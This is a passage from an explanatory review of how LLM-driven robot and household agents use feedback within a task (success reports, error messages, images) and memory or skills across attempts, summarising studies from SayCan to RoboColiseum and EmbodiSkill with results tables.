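All of these explanations remain plausible but unproven for that model's failures on physical robots, because its robot studies did not vary the possible causes one at a time. *Perception or Reasoning?* (2026) proposes a way to do this for visual tasks. It first gives a model better visual information but leaves the reasoning to the model. It then gives the model stronger reasoning based on what the model originally saw, and counts how many failures each change fixes.

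## How does feedback during a task correct the next action?

A robot that reaches for a cup and misses can correct itself only if some signal shows that it missed. Since 2022, researchers have tried many signals, including estimates of whether an action will work, reports of whether it did, and explanations of why it didn't. Each signal narrows down what may have gone wrong without fully identifying it. The systems from 2022 and 2023 used models that are now very old, so their success rates matter less than the comparisons within each study.

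### An estimate before the action

SayCan, the kitchen robot system introduced earlier, gets its feedback before it acts. Given an instruction i and a state s, it chooses the skill whose description ℓ has the highest value of

p(ℓ | i) · p(c | s, ℓ)

The two estimates described earlier are the language model's estimate for the next step and the robot's chance of completing the skill (c). The second comes from a value function, a network that learned from attempts rewarded with 1 for success and 0 for failure. If a failed skill never brings the robot closer to the goal, the product of the two estimates is proportional to the probability that the skill makes progress.

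Ahn and colleagues tested the rule on 101 instructions in a mock kitchen. Human raters approved the chosen sequence of skills for 84% of the instructions, compared with 67% when the system used only the language model's factor. The difference was largest for 11 instructions that depended on the robot's current situation, such as putting a can on the counter when the job might already be half done. Raters approved the sequences for 64% of these with the second factor and 18% without it. The robot carried out 74% of all the instructions in the mock kitchen and 60% in a real one.

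SayCan can choose badly after a failure because it adds each attempted skill to the language model's prompt, whether or not the attempt worked. Suppose the robot must bring someone a sponge and fails to pick it up. The prompt now lists the pickup as a finished step, so the language model might give 0.05 to picking up the sponge and 0.8 to going to the person. If the robot has a 90% chance of completing either skill, multiplying that chance by the language model's scores gives 0.045 and 0.72, so the robot goes to the person with an empty gripper. The value function's estimate is correct, since the robot can drive to the person. If the prompt recorded the failed pickup, the language model could reverse its two scores and the robot would try again.

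### Success reports and scene descriptions

*Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) added this kind of record to the prompt. After each skill, the system could report whether the skill had worked, list the objects in view, or both. On the kitchen robot, SayCan alone completed 30.8% of tasks. Success reports raised this to 48.7%, and adding object lists raised it to 60.4%, across 120 trials in total.

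The gains were largest when people deliberately made the robot's skills fail. In those trials, SayCan completed none of the drawer tasks and none of the tasks that combined driving with handling objects. With both success reports and object lists, the robot completed 44% of the drawer tasks and 75% of the combined tasks. A trained classifier produced the success reports, but a person supplied the object lists, so the result does not show what a fully automatic system could do.

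A second experiment shows why the two signals work well together. A robot arm had to finish a stack of blocks or sort objects, with random errors added to its movements. It succeeded in 20% of runs when it looked only once at the start, 45% when it received a new object list after each step, 40% with success reports alone, and 90% with both. The new lists revealed objects hidden at the start, and the success reports prompted the robot to repeat failed placements. The combined effect is large, though each task had only ten runs per condition.

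Success reports can be wrong. Suppose 80 of 100 grasps work, and the detector correctly identifies 90% of the successes and 90% of the failures. It catches 18 of the 20 failures but also reports eight successful grasps as failures. About 31% of its failure reports (8 of 26) are false, and each may cause an unnecessary retry. The two failures it misses are rarer but can do more harm, because the robot carries on as if it were holding the object.

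An agent can't tell from a failure report alone, even a correct one, whether trying again is sensible. In one demonstration, a robot had to put two blocks in a bowl, and one was too heavy to lift. After a person pointed this out, the language model proposed finding a lighter block. Without that hint, the robot might have kept trying to lift the same one.

Better feedback also can't make up for unreliable skills. In a noisy simulation, a description of progress towards the goal raised success at stacking all the blocks from 4% to 26%, but most attempts still failed. Huang, Xia and colleagues also saw planners ignore the feedback and propose actions on objects that weren't there.

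### Reasoning between actions

ReAct, a prompting method from the same year, adds reasoning instead of a new signal. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, let the model write a thought in place of an action whenever it chose to. In their notation, the set of possible actions grows from A to

Â = A ∪ L

where L contains any piece of text. A thought changes nothing in the environment and brings back no observation, but it stays in the model's context and can influence later choices. For example, the model can note that the pepper shaker wasn't in the first sink and decide where to look next.

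The best ReAct prompt reached 71% success on ALFWorld with PaLM, a large Google model of the time. The best prompt without thoughts reached 45%, slightly below the worst ReAct prompt at 48%. Each prompt contained two worked examples of the type of task the agent had to do.

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, argued that these closely matched examples, more than the reasoning, accounted for ReAct's performance. They changed only the examples and measured the percentage of ALFWorld tasks that four models completed:

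| Change to the examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard ReAct) | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
| All thoughts moved to the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 43.3 | 50.0 |
| Thoughts replaced by stock phrases | 30.0 | 41.0 | 36.6 | 30.0 |
| One example from another type of task | 28.3 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 60.0 |
| Both examples from another type of task | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0.0 | 6.6 |

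The last row is strong evidence that these models depended on matching examples. The mismatched examples may have left out commands the agent needed, but that can't be the whole explanation. In a further test, GPT-3.5 Instruct had to put an object somewhere after seeing examples of heating one, which involves picking it up and putting it in a microwave. Its success rate still fell from 18% to 0%.

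The evidence that the content of the thoughts doesn't matter is weaker. Claude 3 Opus lost nearly half its successes when stock phrases replaced the thoughts. Verma and colleagues describe a significant fall in performance with one mismatched example, although two of the four models did not get worse. GPT-4 and Claude attempted only 60 tasks each, so small differences in their results mean little.

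When the examples included two invalid actions and the environment's reply, "Nothing happens", GPT-4's success rate rose from 23.3% to 50.0% and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 27.6% to 43.3%. The other two models changed by only a few points. Perhaps the standard examples, in which every action worked, didn't show some models how to continue after an action was rejected.

ReAct's results vary widely between studies. In *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (2026), GPT-5.4 mini with ReAct completed 38.8% of ALFWorld tasks on the first attempt. It completed 96% of the simple pick-and-place tasks but none that involved cleaning something. A gap this large suggests a missing command or routine more than a general inability to reason. *SGG-ReflAct* (2026) reports 80.6% for ReAct with one of its models, so a ReAct score is hard to interpret without knowing the model and prompt.

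ReflAct, a method from 2025, changes what the model writes between actions by asking it to compare its current state with its goal before choosing what to do. Suppose the agent must heat a mug and put it on a desk, and it is holding the mug, which is still cold. A model that only plans ahead might write "Next, I should go to the desk." Comparing its state with the goal would lead it to notice that it still has to heat the mug. But the comparison relies on the agent's information being accurate. If the agent wrongly believes it has heated the mug, it will still conclude that it can go to the desk.

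*SGG-ReflAct* adds explicit subgoals to this approach. In its tests on ScienceWorld's school experiments, the methods differed most on tasks such as boiling or freezing a substance. Every method had a success rate near zero on growing plants because the agents ran out of steps, a problem that better reasoning can fix only if it also shortens the solution.

### Error messages that name the cause

A more detailed error message can save the agent from guessing why an action failed. *CAPE* (Raman, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) tested this by varying how much information the planner received about an unmet precondition. Its software compared each action's preconditions with the state of the environment and, when an action failed, prompted the language model for a correction.

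The earlier plan for serving hot water shows how such a correction works. The one-armed robot tries to take the mug while it is still holding the kettle. CAPE's three kinds of message would look roughly like this:

| Message | What the model can conclude |
|---|---|
| "Task failed." | The mug may be missing or out of reach, or the hand may be full. |
| "I cannot take the mug." | The same, with the failed action spelled out. |
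| "I cannot take the mug because my hand is not free." | The robot must put something down first. |

With the third message, the correction takes three steps:

1. The model checks the action history and finds that the robot took the kettle and never put it down.
2. It inserts a new action, putting the kettle on the stove, which frees the hand.
3. It repeats the failed action and continues with the rest of the plan.

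The history matters because the message doesn't include what the robot is holding. None of the messages would show that the water is cold, either. A later section covers mistakes like this that go unreported.

Raman and colleagues tested CAPE on 100 household tasks in each of seven VirtualHome scenes. The table shows how often the plans could run, how often human judges considered them correct, and the average number of corrections.

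| Method | Could run | Judged correct | Corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 72.5% | 38.2% | – |
| Trying the model's other suggestions | 76.4% | 38.9% | 7.67 |
| SayCan with perfect knowledge of what is possible | 100% | 28.9% | – |
| CAPE, "Task failed" | 97.6% | 41.1% | 1.08 |
| CAPE, failed action named | 97.9% | 42.2% | 0.93 |
| CAPE, cause named | 98.3% | 42.6% | 0.72 |

Telling the model that something had failed accounted for most of the improvement in whether plans could run. Naming the cause of the failure cut the number of corrections by a third but raised correctness by only 1.5 percentage points. SayCan's plans could always run but were the least likely to be correct, so a feasible action is not necessarily useful. This version of SayCan had to choose from a shortlist of up to 1,500 actions per step, because VirtualHome has more than 50,000 possible combinations of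 action and object.

A better way of matching the model's text to available actions raised correctness from 42.6% to 48.5%, a larger gain than naming the cause produced. Adding three example corrections brought CAPE to 49.6%, its best result. Raman and colleagues also tried CAPE on a Boston Dynamics Spot, a four-legged robot with one arm, where its correctness score was 76% higher than SayCan's in relative terms. The robot could, for example, correct a failed attempt to walk by standing up first. This kind of feedback requires someone to define the preconditions in advance, and a physical robot also needs a reliable way to check them.

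Sometimes inserting one action isn't enough. AdaPlanner, a system from 2023, revises the rest of the plan when the environment doesn't match what the plan assumed. If the stove in the hot-water example is broken, the robot may have to pour cold water into the mug and heat the water in a microwave. Several later steps change, but the robot can still use the mug it has already fetched.

### Judging the result from images

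Detailed error messages make a task easier partly because they give the agent information it would otherwise have to observe for itself. *AsgardBench* (Tupini, Liden and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models revise their plans when they have to rely mainly on images. It has 108 household tasks in AI2-THOR, the simulated home environment described earlier. The simulator moves the agent into position and picks a suitable cupboard or counter, so navigation and grasping cause no failures.

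At each turn, the model receives an image from before its last action and one from after it, along with its past actions and whether each succeeded. It writes a complete plan for the remaining steps, but the simulator carries out only the first step. The model then revises the plan using the new images. In one task, the agent must drink coffee from a mug, wash the mug and put it away. If it sees that the mug is dirty, it has to wash it before adding coffee, which means emptying the sink first if the sink is full.

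Images more than doubled the success rate of all but the weakest models. Removing the reports of success or failure lowered performance, and detailed error messages raised it for every model. Qwen3-VL, Mistral Large 3 and Maverick did at least as well with detailed messages and no images as with images and simple reports. The models that used images best, including GPT-4o, still did much better with images than with detailed messages alone.

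When the agent tries to clean a mug outside the sink, the simple feedback message is "Failure". The detailed message adds "Mug must be in the SinkBasin to clean", which practically gives the next step. A high score with detailed messages is therefore weak evidence that an agent can work out the problem for itself.

An image can show things that are missing from error messages, such as a dirty plate or a full sink, but some changes are hard to see. A toaster looks almost the same whether it is on or off. In AI2-THOR, a held object floats at the bottom of the image and can seem to be resting on a table. Tupini and colleagues added a translucent hand to show when the agent was holding something, and every model did worse without it. Models also did worse without the image from before the action, probably because they could no longer compare it with the image from after.

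Weaker models were more likely to get stuck in a loop or keep attempting impossible actions, while stronger models more often ran out of steps. Some errors were misperceptions, as when GPT-4o mistook a reflection for a fire in a pan. Asking the models to write reminders for the next turn tended to help stronger ones and hurt weaker ones. All the models predate GPT-6 Astra and its current rivals, so the success rates probably understate what the best models can now do.

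### Taking signals away from GPT-6 Astra

The most relevant experiments on a recent model come from RoboColiseum, a robot simulation platform launched on 14 August 2026, according to 机器之心's *对决RoboColiseum！GPT、Claude、Gemini机器人能力PK，险胜之后还有黑马* (2026). The platform's own study, *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), first compared four models using the same control software. The model proposes target positions for the arms and states what it expects to see afterwards. The software rejects impossible targets and gives the reasons, carries out the others, and returns new images and a summary of how the actual movement differed from the requested one.

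The table shows the scores out of 100, along with those of Paimon, the highest-ranked trained robot policy. Robustness measures performance on the instruction-following tasks after changes to the lighting, cameras, image quality, wording or the robot's starting position.

| System | Following instructions | Spatial reasoning | General manipulation | Robustness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
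| Paimon | 89.6 | 67.9 | 66.1 | 86.5 | 77.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.6 | 82.5 | 46.7 | 79.3 | 76.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.4 | 78.3 | 45.9 | 80.4 | 76.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95.5 | 77.7 | 40.0 | 70.4 | 70.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 85.9 | 69.4 | 38.8 | 73.4 | 66.9 |

Gemini used a lower reasoning setting because the higher one was too slow. Each model attempted each case only once, so the difference between Opus and Astra is too small to rank them. The weakness in manipulation is much clearer, since all four models scored well below Paimon.

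Huang, Wang and colleagues then changed one part of the control software at a time and ran GPT-6 Astra on ten instruction-following tasks. This experiment included the tests without motion feedback and depth mentioned in earlier sections. Planning decisions are the model's proposed actions, including rejected ones, and action steps are the commands sent to the robot.

| Set-up | Tasks completed | Average planning decisions | Average action steps |
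|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 9 of 10 | 16.7 | 118.8 |
| No summary of movement errors | 8 of 10 | 35.6 | 146.0 |
| No depth information | 8 of 10 | 21.0 | 158.2 |
| No description of the gripper | 7 of 10 | 51.6 | 186.6 |
| No check of the target against the camera image | 8 of 10 | 43.7 | 118.8 |
| Approximate movements allowed | 10 of 10 | 46.9 | 159.5 |
| Direct control of the joints | 8 of 10 | About the same | 254.3 |

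Removing either motion feedback or depth lowered the success rate from 90% to 80%, but each task was run only once, so each drop reflects a single task. Without motion feedback, the model failed to pick up a block chosen by shape, and without depth, it failed to pick up one chosen by colour. The set-ups with eight or nine successes could plausibly all have the same underlying success rate.

The larger changes in the number of decisions are more suggestive, although one or two long runs can strongly affect an average of ten runs. Removing the movement summary doubled the number of decisions. The model still received new images and the arm's measured position, so it could in principle have worked out the error itself, but being given a comparison of the requested and actual movement seems to have much reduced its trial and error.

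Depth information helps the model estimate how far away an object is, which is uncertain from a flat colour image. Without it, the robot needed a third more action steps but only about four more decisions per task. Neither depth nor the movement summary directly shows whether the gripper has a firm hold.

The largest drop came from removing the description of the gripper's shape and how it makes contact, which isn't feedback. Without it, the model completed seven tasks and took more than twice as long on average. It tended to keep the gripper at its original angle even after failed grasps. An agent may need to know enough about its own body to think of a different grasp before it can use a failure report well.

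Rejecting impossible movements also had a drawback. The full system rejected any target that the arm couldn't reach exactly, while a looser version moved the arm as close as it could and let the model correct the result. The looser version completed all ten tasks, including an object-straightening task that the full system failed, but it needed nearly three times as many decisions as the full system. Some of that increase may come from the rule that ended a run after 30 rejected targets, since the looser version rejected fewer.

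The record of past actions had the most visible effect on behaviour. Without it, GPT-6 Astra kept repeating a failed placement in two of the four layouts in the block-and-box test described earlier. Those failed runs took 208 and 199 minutes, while the full system took 84 and 47 minutes on the same layouts. In the two layouts where both versions succeeded, removing the record made one run faster and the other slower. This fits the idea that the record helps most after something has gone wrong.

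Chance could still explain the two failures. If history made no difference and chance decided which version failed in each layout, both failures would fall on the version without history a quarter of the time. The repeated placements are better evidence than the success rates that the missing history caused the failures. The next section covers how agents keep lessons after an attempt ends.

### Failures that more feedback did not fix

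Some mistakes persisted even when the models received all the signals. All four models scored zero at stacking bowls in the main RoboColiseum tests, mostly because they kept failing to grasp the rim until they ran out of steps. Their observations showed that the bowl hadn't moved, but they still didn't find a grasp that worked.

Feedback that a grasp failed may not correct the next attempt, because it doesn't tell the model where and how to hold the object (its affordance). In a test with a cooking pot, GPT-6 Astra lined up its two grippers badly when given the original instruction. After Huang, Wang and colleagues added explicit advice on how to grasp the pot, it took hold of both handles and held the pot more steadily. This was a single case, but when the researchers reviewed the recorded runs, they also attributed most manipulation failures to a poor understanding of how to handle objects.

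Unreliable images can also remove the evidence an agent needs to correct itself. When researchers dropped camera frames, blocked part of the lens or added noise, GPT-6.1 Sol's score for following instructions fell from 96 to 18. The other three models lost between 20 and 32 points. A model that does well with clear images may therefore be a poor choice for a robot with a dirty camera.

GPT-6 Astra, controlling a physical two-armed robot, picked up and stacked blocks without depth information, but repeatedly missed when it tried to grasp a towel or a piece of clothing. Once it had a depth sensor, it folded the towel and folded the garment in half. According to 机器之心, the researchers also changed some of the guidance between those attempts, so the improvement can't be attributed to the sensor alone. A more complicated garment fold still failed, although the robot grasped the corners.

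Language models still score low on harder tasks, even when they receive feedback after their actions. *RoboColiseum* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a second set of tests in November, which covers precise assembly, several types of robot, whole-body movement and hands with many joints. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest overall score, 18.3 out of 100, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 13.7. On the tasks for many-jointed hands, no language model scored above 5.2, while π0.5, which was trained on demonstrations of the tasks, scored 16.8. The published scores include no repeated runs, so small differences between models are unreliable, but all eight language models scored low on hand control.

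## How do agents carry lessons from one attempt to the next?

When an attempt ends, a language-model agent normally loses what it learned along the way. Using a model doesn't change its weights (the numbers set during training), and the next attempt starts with a fresh prompt. An agent that works out how to grasp a bowl on Monday must work it out again on Tuesday, unless something saves the lesson and puts it back in the prompt. In the notation of the first section, memory adds a term m to what the model sees:

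aₜ ~ π(· | hₜ, u, m)

Here m can hold written notes, records of earlier actions, or skills stored as text or code. The files that models keep from practice in AA-Robotics-Sim are one example. Because the model stays the same, any improvement has to come from m, but m can also introduce new mistakes.

### Notes on a failed attempt

Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, had agents write their own advice after a failure. The loop has four steps:

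1. The agent attempts the task, for example with ReAct.
2. An evaluator scores the attempt.
3. After a failure, a language model reads the trajectory, the score and any earlier notes, and writes down what went wrong and what to do instead.
4. The environment resets, and the agent tries the same task again with the notes in its prompt.

The memory usually holds one to three notes, and the oldest drops out when a new one arrives. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) still uses this loop with the same limit of three.

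On ALFWorld, the agent stopped to reflect when it had repeated an action with the same result for more than three cycles or had taken more than 30 actions. Over 12 rounds of attempts, it solved 130 of 134 tasks. An agent that could also start over, but without notes from earlier attempts, stopped improving after six or seven rounds and finished about 22 percentage points lower, so the notes helped beyond the benefit of extra attempts. The 130 includes every task solved at least once across the rounds, so it doesn't predict how often the agent would succeed at a new task.

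Notes on one task seem to help little with others. In *Empowering Large Language Model Agents through Action Learning*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write notes on three ALFWorld tasks of each type, then tested it on the remaining tasks. The average success rate was 54.7% with the notes and 53.7% without. Much of Reflexion's original gain may have come from remembering facts about one room, such as where the lamp was.

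Reflexion also failed on WebShop, a simulated online shop. Shinn and colleagues stopped that experiment after four rounds because the agent wasn't improving and its notes weren't useful. They concluded that the method can't solve tasks that require a lot of varied exploration.

### Programs that worked

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), an agent that explores Minecraft using GPT-4, stores working programs instead of advice. With one prompt, GPT-4 proposes a task based on the agent's situation and the tasks it has already completed or failed. With another, GPT-4 writes a program for the task, drawing on the five most relevant stored programs. After the program runs, GPT-4 revises it using error messages and feedback from the game, such as how many planks are missing.

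GPT-4, prompted separately as a critic, checks whether the task is complete. If it is, the agent saves the program to the library with a description, so that it can find the program later. Later programs can call earlier ones, so a routine for crafting a tool can reuse one for collecting wood. After four unsuccessful rounds, the agent moves on to another task.

Wang and colleagues tested the library by starting agents in a new world with an empty inventory and giving them four unfamiliar tasks, three times each. Voyager completed all 12 attempts and averaged 18 to 21 rounds of prompting, depending on the task. Without the library it completed 11 and averaged 26 to 36 rounds, so the library mostly saved time. AutoGPT, a weaker agent, benefited more, completing four of the 12 attempts with Voyager's library and none without it.

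Removing the critic cut the number of different items the agent discovered by 73%. But the critic also made mistakes, such as sometimes failing to recognise that having spider string meant the agent had beaten a spider, and it would then reject a working program. Approving a faulty program can do more lasting harm because later programs may build on it.

Suppose half of all new programs work, and a critic approves 90% of the working ones and 20% of the faulty ones. Of every 55 programs it approves, 10 are faulty. If a new skill calls three approved programs and their faults are independent, the chance that all three work is about 55%.

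### Was the skill wrong, or did the agent ignore it?

An agent can fail even when its stored advice is good. Suppose a skill includes the rule "open a closed cabinet before putting anything in it", but the agent ignores it and tries to put a plate in a closed cabinet. Rewriting the rule would make the skill worse. *EmbodiSkill* (Ju, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method designed to separate such lapses from faults in the skill.

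The skill is a text in two parts:

S = (S_body, S_app)

The body contains the instructions. The appendix contains no new rules, only reminders about rules in the body that the agent has failed to follow. After each attempt, a language model compares the trajectory with the current skill and may write a reflection of one of four types:

| Outcome | Type | What the model concluded | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
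| Success | Discovery | The attempt revealed something useful that the skill lacks | New instruction in the body |
| Success | Optimization | An instruction is valid, but there is a better way to carry it out | That instruction |
| Failure | Skill defect | An instruction is wrong, incomplete or too vague | That instruction |
| Failure | Execution lapse | The instruction is valid, but the agent didn't follow it | Reminder in the appendix |

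For the last three types, the model must identify the relevant instruction and cite evidence from the trajectory. For a lapse, it must also describe how the agent's actions differed from the instruction. It can write nothing if the evidence is unreliable. After enough reflections accumulate, the model merges duplicates, resolves or discards conflicting suggestions, and edits only the affected instructions. It updates the appendix last so that the reminders match the new body.

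The environment supplies the success or failure signal, but the diagnosis is entirely the language model's judgement. Defects and lapses, as defined here, also don't cover every failure. For example, an agent might follow a sound instruction and fail because it mistook one object for another.

Ju and colleagues used GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Flash to revise the skill and smaller models to carry it out. The skill developed on training tasks and stayed fixed during each test. The table shows success rates on the 134 ALFWorld test tasks:

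| Acting model and revising model | No skill | Initial skill | Skill revised without diagnosis | EmbodiSkill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, GPT-5.2 | 46.3% | 65.7% | 70.9% | 86.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, Gemini 3 Flash | 46.3% | 59.0% | 67.9% | 85.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, GPT-5.2 | 61.2% | 73.1% | 78.4% | 93.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, Gemini 3 Flash | 61.2% | 79.9% | 85.8% | 87.3% |

In three of the four pairings, EmbodiSkill beat undiagnosed revision by 15 to 18 percentage points. In the fourth, the difference was two tasks. The comparison removes several features at once, including the four types, the targeted edits and the separate appendix, so it supports careful revision in general but doesn't isolate the benefit of telling a bad skill from bad execution. Ju and colleagues also don't report how often the diagnoses were correct.

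The paper's claimed 31.58% improvement over GPT-5.2 acting without a skill is relative; the gain is 22.4 percentage points, from 70.9% to 93.3%. GPT-5.2 might also have improved if it had received the skill. The highest score may slightly overstate performance, because Ju and colleagues tracked the test score through ten revisions and report that it reached 93.3% during those revisions.

Other memory systems did less well. Mem0, which retrieves information from past attempts, lowered Qwen2.5-14B's success rate from 46.3% to 12.7%, but slightly helped the larger Qwen3.5-27B. A weaker model may be more easily misled by extra material in its prompt.

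EmbodiSkill also helped on two parts of EmbodiedBench, where the agent works from images. With Qwen3-VL-32B acting and Gemini making the revisions, success rose from 34.7% to 52.3% at handling objects and from 46.3% to 61.3% at navigation. The best results from other memory systems were 45.0% and 52.0%, respectively. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL improved overall but still completed at most 3% of long navigation tasks, so good instructions didn't make up for its inability to carry them out.

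### What is worth saving?

Reflexion and EmbodiSkill turn experience into written advice. *Robot Manipulation with GPT-6-Astra* (He, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared written advice with fuller records. A wheeled robot with two arms had to drive to an elevator and press the call button. Each trial started a new session with only the materials the researchers supplied.

In simulation, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 30 trials from a fixed starting position, so the useful measure is time. The past experience always came from the same successful attempt. The table gives average times in seconds, with three trials per cell:

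| Information about the robot's body | No experience | Written summary | Summary and images | Summary, images, actions and robot states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic controls only | 1,025 | 878 | 851 | 321 |
| Full geometry and camera details | 437 | 542 | 500 | 289 |

Full information about the robot's body cut the time by 57% without any past experience. Most of that gain came from files giving the robot's exact dimensions and joints, which GPT-6 Astra used in its calculations. A verbal description didn't help, and the average time with one was 1,160 seconds.

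The full record of the earlier attempt cut the time by 69%. The written summary made much less difference, and when the model already had the geometry, trials with the summary were slower than trials with no experience. The summary probably left out what took longest to find. All six trials with the full record reused the same three angles for the right arm. At nine new starting positions, up to a metre away, the record still cut average times by 58% to 63%. Arm and head movement commands fell from 24.7 to 4.6 per trial, while driving commands fell only from 36.2 to 31.9. He and colleagues didn't test whether the three angles alone would have worked as well.

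The 12 physical trials took place in a different lobby with a different button. The robot took an average of 740 seconds without extra materials, 348 seconds with body files from the simulation, and 371 seconds with the simulated experience. Each average comes from only three trials, but every trial with either kind of material was faster than the fastest trial without extra materials. With experience from a physical attempt, the robot averaged 293 seconds across three starting positions, two of them new.

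Some of the experience transferred from simulation was unhelpful. In two of the three physical trials with simulated experience, the robot first drove left and then had to correct to the right, probably because the simulated attempt had also begun by driving left.

GPT-6 Astra also produced a reusable skill. During one trial, it wrote a short program that moved the robot slightly, checked the camera image for the button's red light, and repeated. He and colleagues turned this into two general routines, one that made a single movement and one that repeated until the light came on. In 27 simulated trials starting near the button, the routines took 120 and 118 seconds on average, compared with 169 seconds without a supplied routine. The repeating version couldn't change direction by itself, so it lost its advantage when the robot was badly aligned.

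Accumulating advice didn't reliably help. In an earlier series, the agent added to its notes after each of six simulated attempts. Its time fell from 18 minutes 37 seconds to 14 minutes 10 seconds by the fourth attempt, then rose to nearly 20 minutes on the fifth, and the sixth attempt failed. A single series is weak evidence, and when the researchers repeated the trials with the notes from the fourth and fifth attempts, the robot succeeded every time.

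### How a false diagnosis becomes a lasting rule

Shinn and colleagues present one example as a success, although the agent seems to have misdiagnosed its mistake. The agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It took the mug from desk 1, where the lamp also stood, then went to desk 2 and tried to use a lamp that wasn't there. In its note on the failure, the agent wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and recorded that the lamp was on desk 1. On the next attempt, it went to desk 1, picked up the mug and switched on the lamp.

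Knowing the location was enough to solve the task, and the mistaken rule about searching for lamps first did no harm because the agent was repeating the same task in the same room. In a different home, the location would be useless, but the agent would still have the mistaken rule.

A bad rule can also prevent the agent from collecting evidence that the rule is wrong. Suppose a robot fails to take a mug from a cupboard because its hand is full, and it stores the rule "mugs in this cupboard cannot be picked up." Next time, it searches the kitchen, finds another mug on the table and completes the task. The success seems to confirm the rule, although the detour was unnecessary. Since the robot no longer tries the cupboard, it never finds out that it could have taken the mug with an empty hand.

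False reports of success create a similar problem. In *From Language to Action*, Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated household robot two kinds of memory. Working memory held the current task and a scratchpad for plans. Episodic memory held reports on past attempts, which the agent could search by similarity to the new task. Each report included the agent's belief about whether it had succeeded.

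DeepSeek V3.1 reported success in all 306 of its attempts to swap two objects, but only 75.5% of them succeeded, so about a quarter of its reports were false. An agent that retrieves a false report may copy a plan that failed.

Adding up to three memories had no clear effect on success across the models. It slightly helped GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek, while Qwen3 Coder got slightly worse at swapping objects. Shaji and colleagues suspect that wrongly labelled memories caused this decline, but didn't test this by correcting the labels. The memories did generally reduce the number of tool calls. Records of failed actions can also be useful. For example, several models tried to put a television on a shelf, and an agent that remembers this failure can skip the attempt. The objects always started in the same places, which makes old plans easier to reuse than they would be in a real home.

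### The model's judgement and the environment's signal

How far to trust a stored lesson depends partly on how well language models judge actions. Li and Zhong (2025), in *How well can LLMs provide planning feedback in grounded environments?*, compared models' judgements with those of an optimal policy. The table shows the accuracy of DeepSeek R1, the largest reasoning model they tested on text descriptions:

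| Environment | Choosing the better of two actions | Naming a best action | Judging whether an action is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff Walking, a small grid | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| HierarchyCraft, a crafting game | 89% | 78% | 91% |
| ALFWorld | 83% | 83% | 76% |
| Robot arm lifting an object | 56% | 0% | 46% |

R1 did well in simple text worlds, but its accuracy was close to chance when it had to pick the better of two actions for a robot arm. Models that saw an image picked correctly up to 82% of the time, but none could name the right movement. These models are old, so current ones may judge actions better.

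An accuracy of 76% per action is low for reviewing a whole attempt. If errors were independent, a model that judged ten actions would get all ten right only 6% of the time. However, a reviewer knows how the attempt ended, which Li and Zhong's models did not.

A simulator can reliably check whether the mug is on the desk, but a bare report of failure doesn't identify the step that caused it. Reflexion's programming experiments show that reflection works better when combined with test results. On 50 hard problems, GPT-4 solved 60% without reflection, 52% when it reflected without running any tests, and 68% when it reflected on test results. Bad tests could cancel the benefit. On one set of Python problems, about 16% of the solutions that passed the model's own tests were wrong, and Reflexion scored 77%, below the 80% baseline.

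The most direct protection against a false diagnosis is to try the proposed change before keeping it. Zhao and colleagues' system, LearnAct, stores skills as Python functions and writes four possible revisions after an error. It runs each on three training tasks and keeps the one with the highest score:

μ = share of tasks solved + share of actions that ran successfully

With this selection, GPT-4 completed 72.2% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 62.4% when the system simply accepted a single revision. Even with it, too many rounds of revision made the skills fit the three training tasks too closely and work less well on others.

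Such testing is slow on a physical robot. Trying four revisions on three tasks would take 12 attempts, or more than an hour at the elevator robot's pace of about six minutes each. The robot also needs a reliable way to tell whether an attempt succeeded. In the physical elevator trials, the button was stiff and its light unreliable, so a person reported success as soon as the gripper touched the button. The physical experience that He and colleagues reused came from one of these trials, so a robot that copies it may learn to touch the button without pressing it.

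## How does training on interaction change the model's choices?

Stored notes and skills help only if the agent retrieves and follows them. Training instead changes the model's weights, so after enough mistakes in simulated kitchens, the model becomes less likely to repeat them in similar situations, even with no reminder in its prompt. We therefore write the policy π from the first section as π_θ, where θ is the weights that training adjusts.

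A model can learn from an expert's attempts, from corrections of its own errors, or from a reward based on the results of its own attempts. Most published experiments use open models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, which university groups can afford to train. The success rates in these experiments are therefore most useful for comparing methods, and are a poor guide to what the largest models could achieve.

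### Why copying an expert is not enough

The simplest method is behavioural cloning. Researchers collect successful trajectories from an expert, which can be a person or a program, and train the model to predict the expert's next action by minimising

L(θ) = −E[log π_θ(aₜ | hₜ, u)]

The loss is small when the model gives a high probability to the expert's action aₜ after the history hₜ. But every history in the training data comes from the expert, who doesn't reach for a third object with both hands full. The data therefore contains no examples of what to do after such a mistake.

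A small error rate can then lead to many mistakes. According to *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), an agent that errs with probability ε in the situations an expert reaches can make as many as T²ε mistakes, on average, over T steps. If ε is 1% and the task takes 20 steps, an agent that recovers immediately from each mistake makes 0.2 mistakes on average, while one that gets every step wrong after its first mistake makes about 2. The theoretical maximum, T²ε, is 4.

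The same paper proposed a remedy called DAgger. The learner acts, the researchers record the situations it reaches, and the expert supplies the right action for each one. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) explains that this reduces the mismatch between the situations in the demonstrations and those the learner reaches. The drawback is that the expert has to keep supplying actions throughout training.

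### Learning from rejected actions

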